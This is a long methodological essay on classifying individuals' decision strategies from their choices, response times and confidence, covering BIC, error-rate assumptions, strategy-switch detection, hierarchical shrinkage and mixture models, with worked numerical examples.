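Equal weighting ranks first by BIC and take-the-best ranks last. Take-the-best makes the choices slightly more probable than guessing does, but not by enough to offset BIC's penalty of 2.3 for the error rate. The BIC difference of 1.55 between equal weighting and guessing corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1 for equal weighting, short of the usual threshold of 3. These ten choices are therefore only weak evidence that the person followed any strategy.

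In this example, the ten choices that the person actually made are 5.6 times as likely under equal weighting as under take-the-best. Glöckner's likelihoods of 0.30 and 0.25 make the two strategies look almost equally good because they are probabilities of different events. The first is the probability of exactly eight matches with equal weighting, and the second is the probability of exactly six matches with take-the-best. Six matches can occur in 210 orders and eight in only 45, which inflates the second likelihood more than the first. The full method avoids this by counting choices separately for each type of problem, because the number of possible orders is then the same for every strategy.

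Even so, equal weighting may lead because of only two choices. The numbers in the example can arise if the two strategies predict different choices on only two of the ten problems and the person chose what equal weighting predicts both times.

With ten choices, a strategy has a better BIC than guessing only if it matches at least eight of them. If two strategies predict different choices on four of the ten problems, someone who guesses throughout has about a 10 per cent chance of being classified as using one of them. Someone who uses equal weighting with an error rate of 0.2 matches that strategy on at least eight choices only 68 per cent of the time.

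### Why counting matches misleads

In Glöckner's example, simply counting matches would have picked the same strategy. Counting goes wrong when a strategy predicts a guess on some of the problems. A design in Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen's *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* (2017) includes such a case. It has four types of problem, each offering two options described by four cues with validities of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent.

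| Type | Cues in favour of A | Cues in favour of B | Take-the-best | Equal weighting | Weighted adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | none | A | A | A |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | A | guess | A |
| 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | 1 | 2 and 3 | A | B | B |

Suppose Ben counts cues and answers ten problems of each type. He makes one error on each of types 1, 3 and 4, and on type 2, where the counts tie, he happens to pick A six times. His choices match weighted adding on 33 of the 40 problems and equal weighting on 27 of the 30 where it makes a definite prediction. If the researcher counts each tie as half a match, equal weighting scores 32, so weighted adding fits better even though Ben did not use it.

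The likelihoods reverse this. Weighted adding is fitted with a single error rate of 0.175, but Ben departed from its predictions on 40 per cent of the type 2 problems and only 10 per cent of the rest. Equal weighting predicts this pattern. Its log-likelihood is −16.7, against −18.5 for weighted adding, so Ben's choices are about six times as probable under equal weighting.

Glöckner reports that in Bröder and Schiffer's simulations the method misclassified fewer than 20 per cent of people when error rates were at most 25 per cent. He suggests rejecting any strategy with an error rate of 0.3 or more when a person has made few choices, because that person may be guessing. The choice of problems also affects how guessers are classified. In Glöckner's own simulations, the method classified some of them as users of equal weighting, which predicted a guess on four of his six problem types.

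Weighted adding can produce the same choices as either take-the-best or equal weighting, so Glöckner treats the shares of people classified as using these two simple strategies as upper limits.

Weighted adding comes in several versions. Some researchers weight a cue by its validity, while Glöckner first subtracts 0.5, because a cue that is right half the time carries no information. If only the best of the four cues favours A, and only the two weakest favour B, the first version gives B the higher score (1.3 against 0.9) and the second gives A the higher score (0.4 against 0.3). A researcher who tests just one version may therefore misclassify a person who uses the other.

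### Adding response times and confidence

Glöckner wanted to separate two strategies that lead to essentially the same choices but should take different amounts of time. One is weighted adding, done as a deliberate calculation. The other is parallel constraint satisfaction, a model of intuition in which a network of cues and options settles on the most coherent interpretation.

Someone who adds up all four weighted cues needs the same number of steps on every problem, so all problems should take about equally long. A person using take-the-best should be faster when the first cue decides, and more confident when the deciding cue has a higher validity. For the network model, Glöckner simulated how many cycles the network needed to settle on each type of problem. He then assumed that the logarithm of a response time varies normally around

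$$\mu_j = \mu + R\,t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the relative time that the strategy predicts for problem type *j*, and *R*, which cannot be negative, is the size of the differences for this person. Confidence gets an equation of the same form. Multiplying the likelihoods of the choices, times and confidence ratings gives one score for each strategy.

Glöckner tested this on simulated people who answered 60 problems, ten of each of six types. The method identified users of take-the-best and equal weighting almost perfectly, and weighted adders nearly as well. For simulated people who followed the network model, it gave acceptable results only if response times for their slowest and fastest types of problem differed by at least one standard deviation. When the difference was smaller, the method classified most of them as weighted adders. With 120 problems, results were satisfactory for a difference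 of 0.75 standard deviations but still poor for 0.5. Using response times and confidence also made the method less likely to confuse strategies that choices alone can separate.

A simpler case shows why BIC can miss small differences in response time. Suppose one strategy predicts equal times and another predicts that ten of the 60 problems take longer. If those ten take one standard deviation longer, BIC selects the second strategy in roughly 85 per cent of cases. If they take half a standard deviation longer, the figure is only about 40 per cent, because the improvement in fit is often smaller than the penalty for *R*. A person classified as a deliberate weighted adder may therefore just have response times too variable to show a pattern.

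That calculation uses a sample size of 18 in the BIC formula, as Glöckner did. Each simulated person produced 180 data points, but ten answers to nearly identical problems are not independent, so he counted six problem types times three measures. He tried both numbers and kept 18 because it caused less bias towards strategies with fewer parameters.

Multiplying the three likelihoods assumes that choices, times and confidence are independent once the strategy's predictions are accounted for. Glöckner defends this assumption by pointing out that the method already allows for correlations that a strategy predicts, such as low confidence on slow problems. But if Anna loses concentration on one problem, she may be both slower and less sure than any strategy predicts, and the method will treat that as two separate pieces of evidence. His simulated people had no such lapses, so the simulations cannot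 show how much harm lapses do.

### Letting the error rate depend on the problem

Bröder and Schiffer's method assumes that a person departs from a strategy equally often on every type of problem. This is plausible if errors are slips of the finger, but much less so if the person weighs evidence, since errors should then be more common when the options are close than when one is clearly better.

If each cue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, the evidence for the option that weighted adding favours in Heck and colleagues' design is 2.23 on type 1 problems, 0.81 on type 2, 0.41 on type 3 and 0.04 on type 4. Suppose Anna answers 40 problems of each type and applies the softmax rule to this evidence with β = 2. She will choose the other option on about 1, 7, 12 and 19 of them, respectively. Her average error rate of 0.24 is acceptable, but a constant error rate would produce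 about 10 errors on each type. The G² test from the previous section gives 27.0, above the limit of 7.81, so the researcher would reject weighted adding even though Anna weighted and added every cue.

Heck and colleagues therefore include looser versions of the strategies, which fix only the order of the error rates. For weighted adding, the order is

$$\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon_3 \le \varepsilon_4 \le 0.5$$

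Anna's record satisfies this. A looser version of take-the-best assumes that a person makes more errors when more cues have to be checked. It predicts more errors on type 1, which the second cue decides, than on type 2, which the first cue decides. Weighted adding predicts the reverse, so the pattern of errors helps to identify the strategy.

BIC handles these versions badly. It would give the looser version of weighted adding the same four-parameter penalty as a model in which the four error rates can take any values, even though only 1/384 of the possible combinations meet the constraint. Researchers therefore compare such models by normalised maximum likelihood or Bayes factors. A model with four unconstrained error rates is still useful as an extra candidate. If it wins the comparison despite its flexibility, none of the listed strategies describes the person.

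Heck and colleagues applied both criteria to 104 people who each answered 160 problems. In simulations of their design, more than 90 per cent of classifications were correct for every strategy. Both criteria classified 78 per cent of the real participants as weighted adders of some kind, but one assigned 46 per cent to the strict version and 32 per cent to the looser one, while the other reversed these shares. (The paper's reported percentages and its discussion are inconsistent about which criterion assigned more people to the looser version.) The conclusion that most people combined the cues therefore seems reliable, but the conclusion that a particular person had a constant error rate depends on the criterion.

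The strict version of take-the-best was selected more often than the looser one, by 7 per cent to 2 or by 6 per cent to 3. Heck and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that extra steps cause extra errors, but it is weak evidence because it comes from about nine people.

### Probabilities instead of a verdict

A fully Bayesian classification gives the probability of each strategy, averaged over all the error rates that the researcher considers possible. In Glöckner's example of ten choices, assume that equal weighting, take-the-best and guessing are equally likely beforehand, and that any error rate from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely under the first two. The probabilities after the choices are then 71 per cent for equal weighting, 18 per cent for guessing and 11 per cent for take-the-best.

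This is more informative than the label "equal weighting" because it gives the chance that the label is wrong, but it depends on the prior. The odds of equal weighting against guessing are 4 to 1. If the researcher allowed error rates up to 1, so that the person might usually do the opposite of what the strategy recommends, the odds would fall to about 2 to 1, close to the BIC result. An error rate above 0.5 makes little sense for someone who uses a strategy, so a prior that stops at 0.5 is easier to defend.

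### When a person changes strategy

All the methods so far assume that a person uses one strategy from the first problem to the last. This is often doubtful, because people learn, get tired and try things out. If the assumption is wrong, the result can be misleading as well as less precise.

Suppose Anna answers ten problems of each of Heck and colleagues' four types, in mixed order. She uses take-the-best for the first 16 problems and equal weighting for the other 24. She makes no errors and picks A half the time when the cues tie. She chooses A 10 times on type 1, 7 times on type 2, 10 times on type 3 and 4 times on type 4. Weighted adding, which she never used, fits these choices best, with a log-likelihood of −18.5, compared with −18.7 for equal weighting and −21.3 for take-the-best.

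The G² test would reject weighted adding here (11.4 against the limit of 7.81), but not if she had answered half as many problems in the same proportions.

#### Switching back and forth

Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, extend the classification to people who switch strategies from one choice to the next. They compare a model in which a person follows a single strategy but sometimes makes errors with one in which a person uses each of several strategies with some probability and applies it without error. Errors should affect all problems alike, but switching affects only problems where the strategies predict different choices.

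For example, a person who answers 30 problems each of types 3 and 4 might choose A on every type 3 problem and on 20 of the type 4 problems. Take-the-best with an error rate of one sixth has a log-likelihood of −27.0. A mixture that uses take-the-best two thirds of the time and weighted adding otherwise has a log-likelihood of −19.1. Both models have one parameter, so the mixture explains the choices much better. However, a weighted adder who sees type 4 problems as near ties would also choose inconsistently on them, so the mixture is not the only possible explanation.

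A mixture of two strategies can fit more records than a single strategy with an error rate of up to 20 per cent, so Davis-Stober and Brown compared the two models by normalised maximum likelihood. This method agreed with BIC on 19 of 25 simulated records.

They then reanalysed a 1969 experiment by Tversky, a classic source of evidence that some people have circular preferences, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Mixtures of non-circular strategies best described six of the eight participants, and a circular strategy with errors best described the other two. The strategy identified therefore depends heavily on how inconsistent choices are modelled, since what looks like a strange strategy may be an alternation between two ordinary ones. But none of the models compared allowed a person both to switch strategies and to make errors, which is probably what most people do.

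#### Finding the moment of a switch

A mixture ignores the order of the choices, but if a person changes strategy only once or twice, the order contains most of the evidence. In Anna's case, a model with one switch after problem 16 has a BIC of 19.4, compared with 40.8 for weighted adding, because each strategy fits its part of the record perfectly. Real records are noisier, and the researcher does not know in advance where a switch occurred.

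Hélie, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Trial-by-trial identification of categorization strategy using iterative decision-bound modeling*, developed a way to search for switches in strategy as people learn to sort pictures into two categories, such as bars that vary in width and tilt. A learner may guess, apply a rule to width or tilt alone, or combine the two. On a chart with width on one axis and tilt on the other, each strategy except guessing corresponds to a line between the categories, and the researcher fits that line to the learner's answers.

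The search starts with a person's first 100 trials. The computer fits the four strategies and all 16 switch models, which consist of one strategy followed by another (or by the same one with a different line), and selects the model with the lowest BIC. It then adds one trial and repeats the process. When the same switch model has had the lowest BIC 15 times in a row, with nearly the same estimate of when the switch happened, the computer records a switch and starts again from that trial.

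Hélie and colleagues simulated people who guessed for 100 trials, used a rule about one feature for the next 250, and combined both features for the last 250. They replaced a share of the answers with random ones and simulated 100 people at each noise level.

| Random answers | Average number of switches found (truth: 2) | People with both switches found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.06 | 99 |
| 20% | 1.84 | 83 |
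| 40% | 1.76 | 45 |

The method almost always identified the change from guessing to a rule, and usually placed it within a few trials of when it happened. The second switch was harder to identify. At 40 per cent noise, 89 per cent of the second switches it reported were changes from the rule back to guessing, and only about 2 per cent were correct. A researcher would have wrongly concluded that people went back to guessing just when they had found the best strategy.

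Switches between similar strategies were even harder to detect. When simulated people switched from a rule about one feature to a rule about the other, with 20 per cent noise, the method found the switch in only 19 per cent of cases. Most pictures belonged in the same category under both rules, so only a few trials could distinguish between them.

Hélie and colleagues' tests do not fully support their claim that the method rarely if ever reports a switch that did not happen. Every simulated person in these tests switched, so they do not show how often the method would find a switch in someone who never did. In another simulation with two true switches, the method found an average of 2.21, so some of the reported switches were false.

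The method was also used to reanalyse an earlier experiment by Ell and Ashby on learning to sort pictures. The original analysis, which did not include a guessing model, found that rules about one feature were equally common in the easiest and hardest versions of the task. According to the new analysis, people in the easiest version settled on such a rule early, at trial 23 on average, while four of the five people in the hardest version never settled on a strategy and switched between rules, guessing and combining both features.

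It is psychologically plausible that people switch strategies, but the BIC scores do not favour models that include switching. In the hardest version of the task, the average BIC was 3,093 for the models with strategy switches and 3,073 for the best single-strategy model, where lower is better. A person who keeps to one strategy but answers noisily can look as if they are switching.

The method also needs far more data than most studies of choice collect. Its starting window of 100 trials is longer than Anna's whole record of 40 choices, and the simulations used 600 trials per person. Other kinds of evidence can make up for some of this shortfall. *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning* describes a Bayesian approach by Lee, Gluck and Walsh that allows for switches and uses several measures of behaviour on each trial, including choices and how people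 gather information. *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making* (2021), by Lee and Gluck, extends this approach to estimate each person's tendency to switch together with the group's, and applies it to data from five earlier experiments. When a person's record is too short to determine that tendency, the estimate relies partly on the rest of the group's data.

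## Can other people's data improve the estimates for one person?

A researcher who has 20 of Anna's choices usually also has 20 from each of 50 or 100 other people. The researcher can pool all the choices and fit one set of parameters, as if one person had made them all, or fit each person separately. Lee and Webb (2005) object to both methods in *Modeling individual differences in cognition*, because pooling ignores differences between people and separate fits lose the noise reduction that pooling provides.

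A hierarchical model is a compromise. Every person *i* has a parameter of his or her own, but the model assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution:

$$r_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The computer estimates the average μ, the spread τ and every person's *r* together, from everybody's choices. If people differ very little, τ is close to zero and the result is nearly the pooled fit. If they differ a lot compared with the noise in their choices, the result is close to separate fits. Vieider's *Hierarchical Bayesian Models* also describes the group distribution as a prior for each person that the researcher estimates from the data instead of choosing.

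### How far to move Anna's estimate

The effect is easiest to see with simple proportions. Suppose 100 people each face the same risky choice 20 times, and on average they take the gamble half the time. The variance of the observed proportion from chance alone is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{0.25}{20} = 0.0125$$

Suppose the observed proportions have a variance of 0.0225 across the 100 people. Chance accounts for 0.0125, so real differences between people account for the other 0.0100. The reliability of the proportions, which is the share of their variance due to real differences, is 0.0100/0.0225 = 0.44.

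Anna took the gamble 16 times, a proportion of 0.80. That is 0.30 above the group average, and the best guess is that 44 per cent of this distance is real:

$$0.50 + 0.44 \times 0.30 = 0.63$$

This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. It is justified because people with a true probability near 0.6 are much more common in this group than people near 0.95, so someone who gambles 16 times is more often a 0.6 person on a lucky run than a 0.95 person on an unlucky one. (Chance variance is slightly below 0.0125 when people's probabilities differ. Allowing for that gives 0.64.)

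The table shows the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, for each method when the real variance is 0.0100.

| Choices per person | Group average for everyone | Separate estimates | Shrunken estimates | Shrunken estimate for someone observed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.091 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.63 |
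| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.78 |

With fewer than 25 choices per person, separate estimates are worse than ignoring individual differences. Shrunken estimates are better than either, but their advantage over separate ones nearly disappears by 300 choices. But these are averages over the whole group. If Anna's true probability is 0.80, shrinkage has made her estimate much worse.

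### Do people differ at all?

The same calculation gives a first test of whether people differ at all. If all 100 people had the same probability of 0.5, the observed variance would be about 0.0125. The ratio of the observed variance to this expected variance, multiplied by the number of people minus one, approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Here it is 99 × 1.8 = 178, far above the 5 per cent limit of 123, so people differ. With only ten people and the same variances, it would be 16.2, just below the limit of 16.9, and the researcher could not rule out that everyone had the same probability.

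If the observed variance were 0.0130, the reliability would be 0.04, and the shrunken estimates would all be very close to the group average. Differences in people's rank by proportion would then be mostly due to chance.

The test assumes that each person's choices are independent. If people tend to repeat their last choice, so that successive choices have a correlation of 0.2, chance alone produces almost 50% more variance than the test assumes. The real variance in the example would then be about 0.004 instead of 0.0100, and the reliability about 0.18. Even a clear positive result shows only that people differ in how often they gamble, which could be due to differences in strategy, *r* or the amount of noise.

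### Shrinking a parameter

Estimates of choice-model parameters shrink in the same way, except that their noise usually differs from person to person. Vieider gives an example from an experiment that Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper analysed, in which people in Zurich valued lotteries. The parameter γ measures sensitivity to probabilities and equals 1 for someone who does not distort them. Fitted to participant 9's data alone, γ is 2.08, with an error variance of 0.36. Across the population, γ averages 0.45 with a variance of 0.16. The weight on the participant's own estimate is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, which shrinks the estimate to 0.95.

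If the weighting curve's other parameter is set to 1, a γ of 2.08 means that participant 9 treats a 10 per cent chance as 1 per cent, whereas a γ of 0.95 means they treat it as 11 per cent. The full hierarchical model gave 0.93. When Vieider also estimated correlations between parameters, the value fell to 0.73, at which a 10 per cent chance counts as 17 per cent. It fell because people with noisy choices tended to have low sensitivity, and participant 9's choices were noisy. The same choices therefore first suggested that this person neglects small probabilities, and finally that they overrate them. The raw fit was too imprecise to show which description is right, and the final value depends heavily on how the other participants behaved.

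The estimated spread also depends on what else the model allows to vary. In a hierarchical version of expected utility fitted to the same experiment, the exponent of the utility function had a standard deviation of 0.36 across people. When Vieider added probability weighting and let the noise level differ between people, the standard deviation fell to roughly 0.08, so most of the apparent variation in how people value money had come from differences the first model left out.

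### When a group fit picks the right model more often

Pooling may help in choosing between models even if it describes Anna poorly. Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin tested this in 2008 with simulated people. They used three pairs of models: exponential and power curves of forgetting, two models of how people sort objects into categories, and two models of how people combine sources of information. They generated data from each model in a pair, giving every simulated person different parameter values, and varied the number of people and the number of trials per condition. Then they fitted both models to each person separately and to the grouped data, and counted how often each analysis picked the true model. When each person had few trials per condition, the group analysis in some situations picked the right model more often than the individual analysis, even though the simulated people differed.

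The earlier example of 100 people who all use strategy A shows how this can happen. With an error rate of 0.3 and five diagnostic items each, about 16 of them look like users of strategy B. But together they give 500 answers, about 150 of which differ from A's predictions. B would fit the pooled answers better only if more than 250 differed, which practically never happens.

In this example, the pooled answer is right because everybody uses A. If 60 people used A and 40 used B, about 270 of the 500 answers would match A. The pooled fit would usually select A with an error rate of 0.46, which describes none of the 100 people. Group fits can be better for identifying the right model, which is easier than recovering each person's parameters. Estes and Maddox could recover parameters reasonably well only from individual fits.

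Some kinds of averaging distort the results less than others. For response times, a researcher can calculate each person's quantiles, such as the 10th percentile and the median, average each quantile across people, and fit one curve to the averages. This preserves the shape of the distribution much better than pooling all the times. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* describes simulations by Rouder and Speckman in which this method beat maximum likelihood in small samples for one common type of curve, because the individual fits were unstable. For some other curves, its estimates do not approach the true values however much data there is, so Rouder and Speckman advise against using it by default.

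Group values can also carry over to a new experiment better than individual values. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies* models people's beliefs about whether healthy food tastes good, using a parameter for the strength of a bias in forming such beliefs. One value for the whole group predicted the average beliefs in a second experiment more accurately than individual values did, but it understated how much people differed. The researchers drew the individual values at random for the second experiment, so they tested whether the spread of values carried over, not whether any one person's value did.

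### Better precision or better prediction?

Researchers have tried hierarchical fitting extensively on cumulative prospect theory, which adds loss aversion to probability weighting. A parameter λ multiplies the value of every loss, so losing 100 dollars can hurt more than winning 100 dollars pleases. With separate curves for gains and losses, the theory has five or more parameters per person, and fitting each person's data alone often gives extreme estimates.

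In 2011, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers compared separate maximum-likelihood fits with a hierarchical model, using parameter recovery and an existing set of real choices, and favoured the hierarchical model. They also found a problem that using other people's data does not remove. Prospect theory can produce loss aversion without its loss-aversion parameter, λ, if the curve for gains bends more than the curve for losses. For example, with exponents of 0.6 for gains and 0.9 for losses, winning 100 dollars has a value of 16 and losing 100 has a value of −63, even when λ is 1. Many combinations of parameters therefore describe a person about equally well, and the researcher has to restrict them, for instance by using the same exponent for both curves.

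Scheibehenne and Pachur (2015) looked at prediction as well as precision. They fitted prospect theory and a rival model, with and without a hierarchical structure, to risky choices that people made on two occasions. The hierarchical estimates changed less between occasions and assigned a higher likelihood to the choices from the other occasion. But the correlations between people's parameters on the two occasions were no better, and neither was another measure of how accurately the models predicted choices. Scheibehenne and Pachur attributed the lack of improvement to strong correlations between the parameters, which made single parameters hard to estimate and may have caused excessive shrinkage.

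Even without that problem, simple shrinkage would produce some of this pattern. Suppose Ben gambles 80 per cent of the time in one session and 60 per cent in the next. With a reliability of 0.44, his estimates become 63 and 54 per cent, so the gap falls from 20 to 9 percentage points. Everyone else's gap shrinks by the same factor, so people keep their order and the correlation between the sessions does not change.

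Similarly, shrinkage mainly corrects how confident a prediction is. If Anna's shrunken estimate of 0.63 is right, the expected log-likelihood over 20 new choices is −14.6 when the researcher predicts with her observed 0.80, −13.9 with the group's 0.50, and −13.1 with 0.63. The raw estimate does worse than a coin toss, as Wilcox's overconfident fits did. But a researcher who only has to say which option Anna will pick would say "the gamble" every time with either 0.80 or 0.63, and be right equally often.

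Shrinkage can change how people rank when their records differ in length. If Ben takes 8 gambles out of 10 and Anna takes 75 out of 100, Ben's raw proportion is higher, at 0.80 to her 0.75. After shrinkage, his estimate is 0.59 and hers is 0.70.

Murphy and ten Brincke reported in 2018 that a hierarchical version of maximum likelihood gave considerably more reliable individual risk parameters than other common methods. They explain that several sets of parameters often fit a person's choices almost equally well, and that the hierarchical method uses information about the population to choose among them. Fitting each person separately selects whichever set fits slightly better, so a few different answers in the next session can change the estimate greatly.

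#### Small neural networks taught by large ones

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found another way to use other people's data. They used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one trial to the next, to model how individual animals and humans learn from rewards. In six tasks, networks with only one to four units often predicted an individual's choices better than the usual learning models. But even these small networks have more parameters than most cognitive models, which is a problem when a person has made only a few hundred choices. For such people, the researchers first trained a larger network on many participants, then trained a small network to match the larger one's predictions for one person. A predicted probability of 0.7 is more informative than the person's actual choice, so the small network can learn more from a short record.

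Like a hierarchical model, this method uses everyone's choices to estimate each person's behaviour. But it has no simple counterpart to the reliability of 0.44, so it is harder to tell how much of Anna's network comes from her own choices. For a person unlike anyone in the training group, the network could predict behaviour that is too typical.

### One flexible model for everyone, or classification first?

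Classifying a person as an expected-utility user is an extreme kind of shrinkage, because it removes any probability weighting from that person's model. People classified as rank-dependent keep their raw estimates. Monroe compared this procedure with fitting the more flexible rank-dependent model to everyone, and judged both by how well they measured people's welfare.

Each simulated person made 80 choices between lotteries, and Monroe fitted models to each person's choices separately. Monroe then used the fits to calculate how much each person gained or lost, by their own preferences, in a set of insurance decisions. The gain from a decision is the sure sum that the person finds as good as the chosen option, minus the sure sum that they find as good as the rejected one. One procedure classified people first and used the winning model for each. The other used rank-dependent utility for everyone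 whose fit gave usable values, and expected utility for the rest.

| | Expected-utility people | Rank-dependent people |
|---|---|---|
| True average gain | about $15 | about $28 |
| Average error, classifying first | −$0.99 | −$7.91 |
| Average error, rank-dependent utility for all | −$1.61 | −$5.30 |
| Average error, classifying first after 400 choices | +$0.02 | −$1.96 |

Using the flexible model for everyone reduces accuracy by 62 cents for expected-utility people and improves it by about 2.60 dollars for rank-dependent people. It is therefore better on average unless more than about 81 per cent of the population follows expected utility. Monroe classified 52 of Harrison and Ng's real participants as expected-utility users and 44 as rank-dependent, and left 15 unclassified. The procedure misses many rank-dependent people, so the real share of expected-utility users is probably lower than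 in this classification.

The errors in the table are averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so an average near zero does not mean that each person's estimate was accurate. The result also depends on the parameter values Monroe assumed and on the assumption that everybody follows one of the two models with the same choice rule.

Even when the procedure correctly classified people as rank-dependent, it underestimated their gains by 4.40 dollars on average, because 80 choices are too few to estimate a rank-dependent model well. A hierarchical model might reduce this kind of error. Monroe suggests estimating a model for people of similar age, sex and education and using the result as a prior for each of them, but did not test this.

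### Testing estimates that have already shrunk

Most researchers want to analyse individual estimates further, for example to compare patients with healthy people. Fitting a hierarchical model, taking each person's estimate from it, and running an ordinary *t* test on those estimates can give badly misleading results.

Suppose a study has 50 patients and 50 healthy people who make 20 choices each, with the same variances as in the earlier example and no real difference between the groups. The researcher fits one hierarchical model to the patients and another to the healthy people. Shrinkage hardly changes the two group averages, but it reduces the standard deviation of the individual estimates from 0.15 to 0.067. The *t* test uses that standard deviation to estimate the uncertainty of the averages, so every *t* value is 2.25 times too large. About 38 per cent of such studies would report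 a significant difference, instead of 5 per cent.

Fitting one hierarchical model to all 100 people and ignoring the groups causes the opposite error. If the true averages are 0.45 for patients and 0.55 for healthy people, everyone's estimate moves towards 0.50, and the estimated difference is about 0.05 instead of 0.10. The *t* test is unaffected if everyone has made the same number of choices, because the spread of the estimates shrinks in proportion. This no longer holds when patients have made fewer choices, which is common.

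Researchers can avoid both errors by giving each group its own average within a single model and estimating the difference between the averages, together with its uncertainty. Vieider lets the average γ depend on sex and finds that women's sensitivity to probabilities was 0.106 lower than men's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.039 to 0.170. A separate regression on the individual estimates would have given an imprecise estimate, such as participant 9's, the same weight as a precise one.

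Estimating everything together can also reduce the number of participants needed. Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics*, simulated an experiment in which people judge whether a series of tones is faster or slower than their own heartbeat. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation in people's bias with 80 per cent power, a hierarchical model needed 20 people with 30 trials each. The usual method, a *t* test on separate estimates, needed 30 people. The simulated people followed the same curve that the model assumed, so the reduction may be smaller with real people. The result also concerns the average difference between two conditions, so it does not imply that 30 trials are enough to describe any single participant.

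### The minority that a bell curve hides

Hierarchical models usually assume that people's parameters, or their logarithms, follow a bell curve. If they don't, shrinkage can move the estimates for unusual people towards values that nobody has.

The earlier example had an average of 0.50 and a real variance of 0.0100. A population in which 90 per cent of people gamble with a probability of 0.467, and 10 per cent with a probability of 0.80, has the same average and variance. A researcher who assumes a bell curve will estimate Anna, with her 16 gambles out of 20, at 0.63, although nobody in this population is near that value. Someone who knew the true make-up of the population would conclude that Anna belongs to the minority with a probability of 92 per cent, and would estimate her at 0.77. The reliability cannot reveal this problem, because it depends only on the variances. If the researcher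 is most interested in the 10 per cent, for example because they have a gambling problem, the bell-curve model makes them harder to identify by pulling their estimates towards the average.

Researchers can guard against this by using a distribution with heavier tails, which moves extreme people's estimates less. They can also simulate a new group from the fitted model and check whether it contains as many extreme records as the real one. In this example, a bell curve would produce too few people with 18 or more gambles. Or they can fit a model in which the population consists of separate types. Vieider adds that a hierarchical model should be used only if nothing known beforehand distinguishes the people in it. If something does, such as a diagnosis, it belongs in the model.

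Trisha Van Zandt, who models response times, points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* that a model with separate parameters for each person still assumes the same equations fit everyone. She moved from separate fits to hierarchical models, partly because these can be extended to account for people performing a task in different ways or changing how they perform it over time.

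Collecting more choices from each person makes the assumed distribution matter less. With 100 choices per person, the bell curve would move an observed 0.80 to 0.74 instead of 0.63. Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* for going much further, testing a few participants on a very large number of trials each. Every participant is then a replication of the whole experiment, and there is little need to use other people's data. They cite vision research, where studies with two or three observers have produced solid results, and Ebbinghaus, who established his law of forgetting by testing only himself.

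Vision research, however, has more precise measurements than studies of risky choice, and a vision scientist quoted by Smith and Little says that individual differences there tend to be small. Three observers can represent many others when people are nearly alike, but a study of three people can't show how common each way of choosing between gambles is. Smith and Little regard studies of a few people and studies of many as ends of a continuum, and accept that the best design for many researchers lies in between.

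## Do people fall into distinct types, or do they differ by degree?

The bell curve in a hierarchical model suits people who differ by degree, but it hid the minority of frequent gamblers in the last example. Comparing everyone's parameters within one model can also miss a difference in strategy, as the Weizmann Institute's *Strategy choice* notes. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a computer told to sort people into two types will do so whether or not the population contains them.

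### Estimating shares without knowing who is who

A finite mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few types, and estimates the types' shares and parameters together. Since the researcher doesn't know anyone's type, the model averages over the possibilities. For person *i*, let $L_k(i)$ be the probability of the whole record of choices if that person uses strategy *k*, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of people who use *k*. The researcher looks for the shares and parameters that maximise

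$$\ln L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,L_k(i)\right]$$

Suppose 90 people use strategy A and 10 use B, and each answers five diagnostic items with an error rate of 0.3. As in the earlier five-item case, an A user has a 16.3 per cent chance of giving more answers that match B than A. If the researcher assigns everyone to the strategy that matches more of their answers, about 15 A users and 8 B users will be labelled B. Only 36 per cent of these 23 people use B.

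The earlier formula for the share of people who look like B users, 0.163 + 0.674*s*, still recovers the true share, since setting it equal to 0.230 gives *s* = 0.10. Individual labels are no more accurate than before, but the researcher knows the rate of mislabelling and can correct the total for it.

A mixture model does the same with the full record instead of the label. In this example, the people divide up as follows.

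| Answers that match B | People expected in 100 | Probability that such a person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 32.7 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 29.1 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 15.0 | 21% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 59% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 88% |

A researcher who only counts matches will label a person with three B answers a B user. That person is probably an A user, though, because A users are much more common. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 10 B users.

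The last column depends on the share of B users, which the researcher doesn't know at the start. In *stratEst*, Dvorak describes the usual solution, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The computer guesses the share, calculates each person's probability of using B, averages these probabilities to get a new share, and repeats. If it starts at 50 per cent here, the share falls to 29 per cent after one round, then to 20, 15 and 13, and settles at 10. When the strategies have unknown parameters, the computer also re-estimates those in each round, weighting each person's choices by the probability that they use the strategy. As with other searches for the best fit, Dvorak's program tries many starting points.

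Even with a known error rate, the estimate of 10 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points in a study of 100 people, so the true share could easily be 2 or 18 per cent. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Adding people makes the estimate of the share more precise but doesn't help identify which people use B. That requires more choices from each person.

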